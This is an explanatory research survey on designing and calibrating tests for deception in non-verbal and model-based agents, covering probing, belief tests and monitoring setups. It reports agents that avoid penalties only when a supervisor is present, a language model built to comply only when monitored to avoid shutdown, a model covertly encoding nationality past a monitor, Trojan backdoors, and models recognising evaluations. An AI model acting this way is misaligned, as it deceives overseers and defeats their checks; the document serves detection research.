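| Who rates the recordings, using raters who don't know which agent made them | Raters still find the pattern * | Raters still find the pattern * | Raters still find the pattern * | Raters find no pattern |

No single row separates all four explanations, but each explanation has a different set of predictions across the rows. The predictions in the first three rows assume that the agent can detect the change and that the investigator pauses training during the test. If training continued, an agent with a misspecified reward could also adapt to a new view or give up a movement that no longer increased its reward. Blind raters should compare the agent's runs with those of an agent that has nothing to gain by misleading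 anyone. Blinding removes the influence of the investigator's hopes for a particular recording, but not the general human tendency to see purpose in movement, so this test can miss projection that the others detect.

The white lines that OpenAI added for the robot hand changed two things in the table at once. They helped the judges see better and, because the judges' choices determined the reward, also corrected the reward. With the lines in place, more training would have stopped the hovering whether the hand was tracking its judges or had only learned a pose that was rewarded. To tell these two cases apart, the researchers would have had to stop training the hand, let it detect the camera's position, and then move the camera.

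## Can an agent's internal states show what it takes another agent to believe?

The tests so far rely on an agent's behaviour. If the agent is a trained network, an investigator can also record the internal values it uses to compute its next action, and change them to see whether its behaviour changes.

### Where to look in a model-based agent

DreamerV3 is an agent whose world model keeps a running summary of the situation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes this summary as a memory combined with a random part that allows for uncertainty. When the agent learns from real experience, the model uses the current observation to fill in the random part. When the agent simulates the future, the model has no observation, so it predicts the random part instead.

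The summary, or recurrent state, is the natural first place to look for a belief, because it holds whatever the agent retains of what it has seen. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) analysed DreamerV3 using 512 numbers from the recurrent state and 1,024 from the random part of the model's state. For the random part, it used the model's probabilities rather than sampled values, which kept sampling noise out of the analysis.

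An investigator can also start from a saved state, feed the world model a series of actions, and see where it predicts the guard will go. If the guard goes left in 80 of 100 imagined futures with a feint and in 30 of 100 without one, the model has learned that the feint makes the guard more likely to go left. This doesn't show that the agent considered the prediction before it feinted. According to *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025), the policy learns from imagined sequences but acts on the current state, so it need not imagine anything when it acts.

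The third place to look is the value estimate, the agent's forecast of its future reward. Suppose the estimate falls when a guard sees the robot's destination, with everything else the same. The estimate then depends on what the guard has seen, or on something correlated with it. But the estimate is a single number, and it may be the same for a misinformed guard as for a sleeping one.

DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct its observations from its state. The state may therefore contain a good deal of information about a guard, even if the policy never uses it. After finding such information, researchers still need to test whether the policy uses it.

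### How probing works

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from another model's internal states. To find out whether a robot's state reveals which exit a guard will take, an investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Stop training the robot, run it for many episodes, and record its internal state at each step.
2. Label each state with the exit that the guard later took.
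3. Train the probe on some of the episodes. A linear probe has one list of weights, *w*ₖ, for each possible answer *k*. It multiplies each number in the state *g* by the matching weight and adds up the results, giving a score *w*ₖ · *g*. The answer with the highest score is the probe's output.
4. Test the probe on episodes that it has not seen. The investigator has to hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring steps of one episode are nearly identical.
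5. Compare the result with those of control probes.
6. Change the state along the direction that the probe has found, and see whether the robot behaves as if the quantity had changed.

The fifth step is necessary because a probe can succeed by learning the task itself, for instance by memorising which starting layouts lead guards to the left. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving the probe a second task with random labels, which it could solve only by memorising. For the robot, each layout might get a random label that stays the same each time the layout appears. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 0.80 on the real labels and 0.45 on the random ones has a selectivity of 0.35.

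Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones. He also notes that probes can extract a surprising amount from random features, so a network with random weights is another useful comparison.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best a model can do on them is memorise the labels and guess the most common label for anything new. A random task may therefore be too unlike the real one for a fair comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control on language models, whose success might be predictable from their position in the text alone. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. A probe that had learned only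 these rates would therefore do equally well on the shuffled labels. The same method can be used for other suspected confounds.

Failure to decode a property is weak evidence that it is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researchers looked.

### Beliefs about what the agent cannot see

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) asked whether agents with memory keep track of the correct probability of each possible state of the world, given everything the agent has seen and done. They called these probabilities the "belief", and could calculate or approximate them because they knew the rules of each environment. They then estimated the mutual information between the belief and the agent's recurrent state, which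 measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

In one task, an agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and has to remember this while it walks. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 possible situations before the end, so a perfect record of the belief contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents' records contained about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The correlation between information and reward was 0.82.

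This version can't separate belief from truth, because an agent that remembers everything is always certain and right. Lambrechts and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent moved in a random direction 30 per cent of the time and could lose track of its position. The best agents had at least 4.5 bits, and the correlation with reward was 0.55. In a third task, where the agent crossed a mountainous landscape using only noisy readings of its altitude, the correlation was 0.59.

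The researchers then added drifting quantities that the agent could partly observe but that had no effect on its reward. During training, the recurrent state came to hold less information about these quantities and more about what did affect reward. This continued long after the agent had found the best policy.

Lambrechts and colleagues studied model-free agents. Learning to reconstruct observations encourages an agent to retain irrelevant details, so the same decline might not occur in DreamerV3. For a model-free robot, the result suggests that training will preserve information about a guard's belief only if that belief affects the robot's reward. The researchers did not alter the recurrent states, so they showed that the information was present but not that the agents used it.

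### Other agents' goals and lines of sight

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked for information about other agents in an agent's internal state. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and each could see the positions of the landmarks and of the other two agents. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more and kept 1,000 of those for testing. For each of the 25 steps in an episode, they trained linear probes to predict from one agent's internal state which landmark another agent would end up covering.

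The first attempt gave misleadingly good results. In one training run, the third agent took the third landmark in 99 per cent of the episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, so a probe could succeed by always giving the same answer. The researchers removed the imbalance by retraining the agents with their order shuffled in every episode.

With the new agents, the probes on the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Probes on the second layer or the raw observations were less accurate. The first hidden layer is computed from the observations, so it can't contain any new information, but the network had put the information into a form that a linear probe could read.

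However, 33 per cent may be too low a baseline. If the agents all end up at different landmarks, a probe that can read only the agent's own destination will predict another agent's correctly half the time. The probes did predict an agent's own landmark better than the others', so part of their success may come from the agent's plan for itself. The label is a future action, which Matiisen and colleagues treat as a sign of intention. They also did not test whether changing the decoded information changed what the agent did.

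In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) later modelled an experiment on the competition between dominant and subordinate chimpanzees. They trained a subordinate agent that gained 1,000 points for eating food the dominant agent could not see and lost 1,000 for eating food the dominant agent could see. The most successful kind of agent saw and moved relative to its own body. It took the food in 93 per cent of the cases where it should have and avoided it in 99 per cent of the cases where it should not have taken it.

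Labash and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, and in three of them a linear probe could reliably detect whether the dominant agent could see the food. But this is a fact about positions and directions, not beliefs. The dominant agent followed no learned policy, and the experiment did not require it to remember anything or to be wrong about anything. Whether it could see the food also determined whether the subordinate should approach, so the probe may have detected the subordinate's decision instead. The researchers call the result only "level 0" perspective taking because the agents needed thousands of episodes of practice on the same task, whereas children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training.

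More recently, *SkyNet* (2026) trained linear probes on the internal states of agents that play a card game, using 44,179 decisions from 150 games. In one version of the agent, which had extra outputs added to make it track hidden information, the probe explained 17 per cent of the variation in the total value of the opponent's hidden cards. In the other versions, it did no better than guessing the average. The probe tested for information about the opponent's cards, not for a second-order belief, which would concern what the opponent thinks about the agent's own cards.

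*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) examines whether an agent comes to represent its partner's traits, such as how fast the partner does each task, without a built-in model of the partner. According to its title, this happens only when it matters, which fits the finding that recurrent networks lose information that doesn't affect reward. But a partner's speed isn't a belief, so representing it doesn't show that the agent represents what its partner believes.

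### Plans that change behaviour when researchers change them

The most complete demonstration comes from a puzzle with only one agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A bad push can make the level impossible to solve, so planning helps. The agent had no explicit world model.

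Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". The agent's internal state has 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers, so a linear probe reading one square in one layer needed only 160 weights, 32 for each of the four directions and 32 for "never". The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its later moves better, which suggests that it used the time to improve its plan.

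They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the state of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the state of a square at the start of the long one. The state *g* of each altered square became *g* + *w*ₖ. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

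| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe's direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe's direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked about 30 per cent of the time in most conditions, so an investigator who tried only the probe's directions would overstate what they had shown. The probe's directions still worked much more often than random ones, which is strong evidence that the agent used the information the probes had found. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also concludes that an agent of this type represents its plan in a way that affects its actions.

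In a game with several agents, the investigator has to let play continue after an intervention. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history that every agent's later decisions depend on. If changing the robot's state makes it take one step left, the effect on the guard may not appear until several moves later.

### Observers that predict others' beliefs

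Some networks predict false beliefs, but they watch other agents and do not act. The best known is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018).

ToMnet took as input the behaviour of agents in an 11 × 11 maze. Each agent had to reach a subgoal and then go to whichever of four objects it preferred. One time in ten, the objects changed places when the agent reached the subgoal. The agents in the main test could see at most two squares in any direction, so they often missed the change and set off towards the wrong place.

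The researchers used this to build a version of the Sally-Anne test. In the original test for children, Sally leaves an object somewhere, the object moves while she is away, and the child has to work out where Sally thinks it is. In the maze, an agent saw its preferred object and then had to leave it to reach the subgoal. If the objects changed places within view, the agent became much less likely to turn back. If they changed places out of view, its behaviour at the next step stayed the same. ToMnet's input included every change, but it still predicted both patterns for agents that were not in its training data, although it distinguished less sharply between what the agents could and couldn't see. It predicted both patterns even when no objects had changed places during its training.

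In a further experiment, the researchers trained the maze agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. The reports came from an extra output and did not affect how the agents moved. The researchers acknowledge that this method needs access to others' beliefs during training, which a real observer seldom has. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) addresses how to learn from scarce data about beliefs.

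ToMnet shows that a network can learn to predict how agents with false beliefs will behave. It doesn't show that an agent trained to get past a guard would learn this, since ToMnet was trained to predict other agents and wasn't rewarded when they made mistakes. Its input also included the whole maze, so its information was always accurate. The networks in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) also receive full information, although they handle longer chains of beliefs about beliefs.

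### Agents trained to predict others' beliefs

Other researchers have built such predictions into agents that act. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a separate network on labelled intentions, such as a partner's intention to pick up an onion in a cooking game. *MetaMind* (2026) proposes a multi-agent world model that infers each participant's goals and beliefs.

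*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the case of the robot and the guard. Its game has two landmarks, a target and a decoy. Two "good" agents try to stay near the target while keeping an adversary away from it. The good agents get a clue to which landmark is the target, but the adversary has to infer it from how they move.

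Each agent learns to state its own beliefs about the game, with the correct answers as training labels. It also estimates what every other agent believes, and it earns a bonus when these second-order estimates are accurate. The network starts from the agent's own belief and adds a learned correction:

estimate of another's belief = own belief + correction.

If the correction is zero, the agent assumes that everyone believes what it does.

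When only the good agents received the bonus, their average reward rose from 2.21 to 2.76, and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When only the adversary received it, the adversary's reward rose to −14.01 and the good agents' reward fell to 1.64. These are averages over five training runs in one simple environment, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

The bonus may have worked by making agents attend more to one another. Oguntola and colleagues report the rewards but not how accurate the second-order estimates were, or whether they were still accurate when the two sides believed different things. Agents receive the bonus for predicting true beliefs as well as false ones. The researchers trained the agents to produce these estimates, so the results don't show whether agents would form them without that training.

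No study appears to have decoded second-order beliefs (beliefs about another agent's beliefs) from the internal states of a model-based agent. The field is active, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), for example, concerns how transformers represent interacting agents. But the published findings on agents that act without words concern hidden facts, other agents' destinations, lines of sight and the agent's own plans.

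### A hidden object and three boxes

An investigator looking for a second-order belief needs episodes in which that belief differs from everything else the probe might read. Suppose that in 80 per cent of episodes the robot and the guard both see where an object ends up. A probe that reads only the robot's own belief will be right about the guard's belief at least 80 per cent of the time.

A design with three boxes avoids this problem. Each episode has three stages:

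1. The object goes into a box while both the robot and the guard watch, and each can see that the other is watching.
2. A shutter blocks the guard's view. The robot sees the object move to another box or stay where it is.
3. A second shutter blocks the robot's view. The object moves again or stays, and nobody sees.

The guard should now believe that the object is where it was after the first stage, and the robot should believe that it is where it was after the second. The object's actual position is the one it had after the third. The investigator can choose the three positions independently, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. With only two boxes, the three positions could never all be different.

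The table groups the combinations into five patterns. The last two columns show whether a probe's output would match the guard's belief if the probe actually read the truth or the robot's own belief.

| Truth | Robot believes | Guard believes | Combinations of this kind | A probe that reads the truth | A probe that reads the robot's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | 3 | Right | Right |
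| Left | Left | Middle | 6 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Left | Middle | Left | 6 | Right | Wrong |
| Left | Middle | Middle | 6 | Wrong | Right |
| Left | Middle | Right | 6 | Wrong | Wrong |

If all 27 combinations are equally common, either of these mistaken probes will be right in 3 + 6 = 9 of them, which is no better than chance. A probe that does much better must be reading something else. The robot's state shouldn't contain the object's true location after a move the robot didn't see, so if a probe finds it there, the setup is leaking it, for example through a lid that sits differently on a full box.

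Unseen moves have to be rare while the robot is learning, as they were in ToMnet's mazes. If the object usually moved when a shutter closed, a well-trained robot would not rely on what anyone had last seen. The investigator should therefore introduce the balanced set only after training ends.

The design also assumes that the robot knows what the guard saw. The robot's second-order belief can be mistaken, and a few extra episodes can test this case. Suppose the guard has a hidden camera and sees the second move without the robot's knowledge. The guard's belief changes, but a probe for the robot's second-order belief should still return the guard's old belief.

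### Line of sight and predicted action

Two confounds remain even with all 27 combinations. If the guard always opens the box where it believes the object is, the probe might detect only the robot's prediction of which box the guard will open. The guard's belief also always matches where it last saw the object, so the robot might store only a record of that sighting. Critics of research on mind-reading in animals raise the same objection.

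The shuffled control can't help when the guard's belief and its next action match perfectly. If every guard about to open the left box also believes the object is there, shuffling the belief labels among those episodes leaves every label the same.

The investigator can separate belief from action by using guards with different jobs. Suppose a red guard opens the box where it believes the object is, a blue guard opens the next box to the right, and a green guard the one after that, starting again from the left when it runs out of boxes. A guard that believes the object is on the left then behaves as follows:

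| Guard | Believes the object is | Opens |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Left | Left |
| Blue | Left | Middle |
| Green | Left | Right |

The robot has to learn these habits before the test. The full design now has 27 × 3 = 81 combinations, and each belief goes with each action equally often. The investigator can train the probe only on red guards and then test it on blue ones to find out whether it learned to read the guard's belief or the predicted action. In the example, the probe will still answer "left" if it learned to read the belief, but "middle" if it learned to read the action.

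The probe should be linear. The robot may represent the guard's colour and its next action separately, and a powerful probe could compute the guard's belief from these even if the robot never does.

An experiment can separate a guard's belief from a record of its sightings only if the guard can also learn where the object is without seeing it. For example, a guard sees the object go into the left box. While the guard's shutter is closed, the object moves to the middle box. When the shutter opens again, the guard sees that the left and right boxes are open and empty. It should now believe that the object is in the middle box, although it last saw the object in the left one. A probe trained only on ordinary sightings should output "middle" if it decodes the guard's belief and "left" if it decodes the record.

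If the same internal code responds to several kinds of evidence and supports different predictions for red, blue and green guards, it does much of what we expect a belief to do, though a sceptic could still propose a rule that takes account of both sightings and empty boxes. Whiten proposed looking for a similar common code in animals.

The final step is to intervene, as Bush and colleagues did. Suppose the robot earns a reward for standing in front of whichever box the guard is about to open. The investigator adds the direction for "the guard believes left" to the robot's state. If the direction does represent that belief, the robot should go to the left box when the guard is red, the middle when it is blue and the right when it is green. If it instead represents "the guard will open left", the robot should go left every time. In a model-based agent, the guard's movements in the imagined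 futures should change in the same way.

The investigator should also check that the robot's own belief about where the object is has not changed, and should repeat the intervention with random directions of the same size. If the robot goes to a different box, these checks help show whether it did so only because the intervention confused it about the object or disrupted its network.

### Whether the difference matters for deception

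A robot that predicts only where the guard will go may learn the same feint as one that represents what the guard believes. Both can count as deceivers under the functional and intention-based definitions, since neither definition requires the signaller to represent the target's belief.

On the traditional definition, the robot that predicts only movements doesn't deceive. Its model doesn't represent the guard's beliefs, so it can't intend to give the guard a false one. It treats the guard much as a person might treat an automatic door.

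The difference also affects what each robot does in new situations. If a familiar red guard takes over the blue guard's job, a robot that represents beliefs can combine what the red guard has seen with what the robot knows about blue guards, and mislead the red guard on the first attempt. A robot that has learned only how this guard responds to each feint would have to learn the guard's new responses. If the guard's job never changes, the two robots might never behave differently.

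For the same reason, a robot trained only with red guards may never represent their beliefs separately from their actions. It would lose no reward by treating the two as one, and the results of Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that model-free training tends to discard distinctions that don't affect reward. If a probe failed to separate beliefs from actions, that would show only what this training had produced. The same network might still learn the distinction among more varied guards.

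## How would one build and check a test for deception in a model-based agent?

The experiment with boxes and shutters tests whether an agent has a belief about another agent's belief. A test for deception also needs an agent that could gain from the other's false belief, and its designers need to know how often the test is wrong.

### A working testbed

Suppose a robot has to leave a building without meeting a guard. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks the left or right exit as the robot's destination and reveals it only to the robot. The guard watches the robot's first few steps and then runs to the exit it expects the robot to use. Researchers should first test the guard with a scripted robot. If the guard runs to the same exit after a feint as after a straight approach, no robot can mislead it by feinting.

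If feinting were the only way past the guard, it would show only that the robot had learned the game. The building needs an honest route to the same reward, such as a door that the robot can bolt behind it. Suppose the straight walk takes six steps, bolting the door adds four, and the feint takes ten in all. Both routes then earn the same return, and researchers can change the number of steps bolting takes to see how the robot responds. A robot that keeps feinting when the honest route is shorter isn't just choosing the route with the highest return.

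Finally, a shutter controls what the guard sees. The robot must be able to tell whether the shutter is open, or it can't adjust its behavior accordingly. If the robot is model-based, its world model should predict that the guard will follow a feint when the shutter is open and ignore it when the shutter is closed.

Casey and colleagues built most of these features into Four Bridges, a game in which four language models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to a player alone, 1 point each to two players, and nothing to a larger group. The fourth, the "death room", costs a player 1 point. Only one player learns which room this is. The game picks the death room afresh each time and gives the rooms random names, so that a player's preference for one room isn't mistaken for knowledge of the death room.

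The informed player had a food room to itself in 91 per cent of games, and this rate varied little with how honest it had been, so honesty did little to reduce its success. That depended on the other players, however. In a separate experiment with different opponents, one model had a food room to itself in 80 per cent of games, but two versions that the researchers had altered to be more honest did so in only 27 and 37 per cent. Researchers therefore need to measure how much honesty reduces an agent's success against the targets they use.

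### With and without a supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an early testbed for comparing an agent's behaviour with and without a supervisor present. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. A tile on the short route carries a 30-point penalty, but only when the supervisor is present, which happens in a random half of the episodes. The agent can always see whether the supervisor is there.

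The designers want the agent to avoid the tile either way, so they keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that always deducts the penalty. The table uses the totals from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment.

| Route | Reward with supervisor | Reward without supervisor | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over the tile | 17 | 47 | 17 |
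| Long, around the tile | 41 | 41 | 41 |

An agent that takes the long route only under supervision earns 44 on average, against 41 for one that always takes it. Both reinforcement learners that Leike and colleagues trained took the short route when the supervisor was absent. The researchers suggest random inspections as one remedy. If the agent couldn't tell whether the supervisor was there, the short route would earn 47 − 30*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of supervision, and the long route would earn more whenever *p* was above 0.2.

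In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt the environment in text for four language models and told them nothing about the goal or the rewards. All four preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. One of them, GPT-5-mini, averaged a reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

That gap of 14.7 can't show whether a model behaves better under supervision. An agent that always takes the short route has an average reward of 32 and a hidden score of 17, while one that takes it only when unsupervised has 44 and 29. The gap is 15 in both cases because it depends only on how often the agent crosses the tile unsupervised. Researchers have to compare the agent's routes with and without supervision directly. An agent that takes the short route in both conditions isn't changing its behavior for the supervisor, but it is no safer than one that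 does.

Safe behaviour can also be accidental. In another of the rebuilt environments, the hidden score rewards agents that don't resist being switched off, and one model scored very well. Çağatan and Zhao found that the model had mistaken the tile that switches agents off for an object to collect.

### Why a difference is not yet deception

The feinting robot should perform the misleading act only when the guard can see. In the supervisor test, any deception lies in the *good* behaviour, which could lead a supervisor to believe that the agent always avoids the tile. But the supervisor in the grid is a variable that switches a penalty on. It has no beliefs and makes no decisions, and the agent may be avoiding the tile only to avoid the penalty.

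The size of the difference is a poor guide too. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a language model traits that they expected would make it follow company rules only when monitored, and compared it with a control model. In a sales task, before any reinforcement learning, the control's compliance was 35 percentage points lower without monitoring, while the constructed schemer's was only 10 points lower. According to a language model that classified their written reasoning, the control complied mostly to follow the policy, while the schemer complied mostly to avoid being taken out of service, so that it could go on helping people.

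A silent agent produces no reasoning for researchers to classify, but they can change the supervisor's role. Suppose the supervisor watches three trial episodes without punishing anything. If it sees no shortcuts, it leaves the tile unchanged for the next ten episodes. Otherwise, it installs an automatic penalty. The agent has learned this rule and is trained to maximize its total reward over all thirteen episodes.

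| Agent | Three trial episodes | Next ten episodes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids penalties one episode at a time | Short route | Long route, because of the penalty | 551 |
| Behaves well until the trial ends | Long route | Short route | 593 |
| Always avoids the tile | Long route | Long route | 533 |

The second agent loses 18 points by taking the long route during the trial, and benefits only through the effect on the supervisor's decision. Researchers can apply the guaranteed-outcome test by letting an agent know that it won't be penalized whatever it does. The second agent should now take shortcuts during the trial, while the third should not. Researchers would still need a probe to find out whether the second agent represents what the supervisor concludes.

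### Agents with known answers

To find out how often a test is wrong, researchers need agents for which they already know the right answer. They can build these by choosing how each agent works or what its training rewards.

| Robot | How researchers build it | What it does when the guard can't see | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | Program it to predict what the guard will conclude and plan accordingly | Goes straight | Deceptive |
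| Honest | Penalise it whenever its movements send the guard to the wrong exit | Goes straight | Not deceptive |
| Likes the left | Pay it a bonus for time spent on the left side | Still swings left | Not deceptive |
| Has a faulty reward | Pay it when something presses a plate meant to detect the guard at the left exit, which the robot can press itself | Still swings left | Not deceptive |

The honest robot alone would make a poor control, because a test that flagged every left swing would classify it and all the deceivers correctly. The same test would wrongly flag the robot that likes the left and the one with the faulty reward, and closing the shutter exposes both mistakes.

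A harder control is a robot that is drawn to the light coming through the open shutter on the left. It swings left only when the guard can see, as the deceiver does. To tell them apart, researchers could replace the shutter with frosted glass, which lets in light but blocks the guard's view. The deceiver should stop feinting once it has learned what frosted glass does, while the other robot should keep swinging left.

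Researchers should set the test's thresholds on one group of robots and measure its errors on another group in new buildings, without telling the testers which robots are harmless. They also need many robots. If a test raises no false alarms among 20 harmless robots, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a test with that rate would raise none among 20 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 harmless robots.

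Security researchers have already calibrated a detector for *Trojans* on agents that don't speak. A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network and that a particular input triggers. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an agent for a boxing game that scored 52 on average in normal play and −63 when the trigger appeared. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a detector trained on reinforcement learners known to be clean or to contain a Trojan. The detector uses how sharply an agent's outputs respond to changes in its inputs and how random its choices are. On one set of agents, it had a 99 per cent chance of rating a random Trojan agent as more suspicious than a random clean one. On agents from new environments, the figure was 98 per cent without further tuning.

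### Deceivers that nobody built

Those figures are impressive, but an agent that plays badly when it sees a trigger may have learned only a reflex. The detector may have learned to recognise the changes that planting a trigger makes to a network, which wouldn't help it find a robot that plans around a guard's beliefs.

Smith and colleagues think trained deceivers pose much the same difficulty as any other model, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes and why it acts. In an example they discuss, one copy of a model summarised loan applications and a second copy decided them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor missed. It may have been covertly passing on the applicants' nationality,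 or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect the second explanation, because the training was so narrow.

If a robot has a built-in model of the guard, we can label it as deceptive or not with more certainty, since its designers know how it plans, but it is less like anything that ordinary training would produce. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tried to make their schemer more realistic by never showing it the behaviour they were looking for, though they chose its traits to produce that behaviour. They also gave their control far less training than the schemer. A detector calibrated on such a pair might learn to recognise the extra training instead of deception, so the deceivers and controls should receive similar amounts of training.

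Researchers can roughly estimate how well a test will detect deceivers that arise on their own by building deceivers in several ways and leaving one kind out of the calibration. Suppose the test catches 90 per cent of deceivers of the kinds used in calibration and 50 per cent of the kind left out. The lower figure is the better estimate for a deceiver that arose on its own, but it may still be too high, because people with similar ideas about deception built all the kinds tested.

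### Checking the verdicts

When a behaviour arises unprompted, no one knows the right labels in advance, so someone has to decide which episodes count as deceptive. Four Bridges is a good example of how to do this, even though its players speak.

Casey and colleagues had three language models label every message without knowing the players' roles, the time of the message, which room was deadly or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combined the labels with the game's record. Neither step used the private thoughts that the players wrote down. For a silent robot, people could mark apparent feints on recordings that don't reveal its destination, and a fixed rule could then compare their marks with the simulator's log.

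The game cut off long messages without telling the sender, so the researchers classified each game twice, once by what the informed player wrote and once by what the others received. The two classifications differed in 13 of 392 games. In ten of those, the player had assigned someone else to the death room, but the cutoff removed that part of the message, so the player had tried to lure someone but appeared to the others only to have kept quiet. Similarly, if the robot feints in front of a closed shutter that it thinks is open, it is trying to deceive but can't have misled anyone.

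The three labelling models led to the same category in 346 of the 392 games, or 88 per cent. Three people also classified a sample of only 24 games. They agreed with the final category 85 per cent of the time on average, with individual rates from 75 to 96 per cent. These figures are some evidence that different judges would apply the rules in the same way, but they can't show whether the rules pick out deception. Casey and colleagues count a player as deceptive if it keeps quiet about the death room, which the traditional definition would not. They report each category separately, so a reader who prefers a narrower definition can recount the games.

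They were also right not to judge the informed player by what happened to the others. At least one uninformed player entered the death room in 94 per cent of games. Even when the informed player had named the room, this happened in 81 per cent of games, partly because the others often doubted the warning. Similarly, a guard can run to the wrong exit even after an honest robot has walked straight to the right one.

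### How many flagged agents are deceivers

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if deceivers are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are deceptive, and a test flags 90 per cent of the deceivers and 5 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 agents, it flags 90 of the 100 deceivers and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 flagged agents, about 15 per cent, are deceivers.

The proportion depends heavily on how common deceivers are. If 20 per cent of agents were deceptive, about 82 per cent of those flagged by the same test would be deceivers. Nobody knows the rate among trained agents, so it makes more sense to use a flag as a reason for further testing than as a verdict. The Trojan detector has the same limitation, since its score of 99 per cent for ranking pairs of agents doesn't measure what share of the agents it flags in practice would contain a Trojan.

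A second test with the same error rates can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes. In the table, an agent counts as flagged only if it fails every test used. The last row shows the results if half of the harmless agents that fail the first test also fail the second.

| Tests | Deceivers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged agents that are deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 90 | 495 | 15% |
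| Both, with independent errors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Both, with shared false alarms | 81 | 248 | 25% |

Two tests are likely to raise false alarms on the same agents when they have the same weakness. The robot that likes the light would fail every test that only opened and closed the shutter. A guaranteed-outcome test and a probe for the guard's belief have less in common, although a robot that understood neither the guard nor the shutter could trigger false alarms on both. The earlier table of rival explanations also lists several tests that innocent agents should fail for different reasons. Researchers can measure the overlap by running both tests on the same harmless robots and counting how many fail both.

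Flagging only agents that fail both tests also lets more deceivers through, 19 of the 100 instead of 10. If researchers instead flagged agents that fail either test, they would miss only one deceiver but would flag about 965 harmless agents. These figures again assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If the ten deceivers that pass the first test do so because they recognise it as a test, they may pass the second as well.

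### When an agent passes

With the first test alone, 9,415 agents pass, and 10 of them are deceivers. A pass therefore lowers the probability that an agent is deceptive from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But if 60 per cent of deceivers recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 36 of the 100, and a pass lowers the probability only to 0.7 per cent. If every deceiver recognised the test, a pass would not lower the probability.

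Calibration won't reveal this problem if the constructed deceivers had no reason to tell tests from ordinary operation. Researchers should therefore build some that have one, for example by penalizing them during training for feinting in the test building but not elsewhere.

An agent can behave differently during a test without understanding what a test is. The digital organisms that stopped copying themselves when examined were responding only to the test's inputs, which were always the same. Leike and colleagues give the example of diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. Language models may detect more. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model who had probably written the prompts in an honesty benchmark, it very often named AI researchers or engineers. Casey and colleagues suspect that any players who recognised Four Bridges as an evaluation deceived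 less, in which case the reported deception rates are too low.

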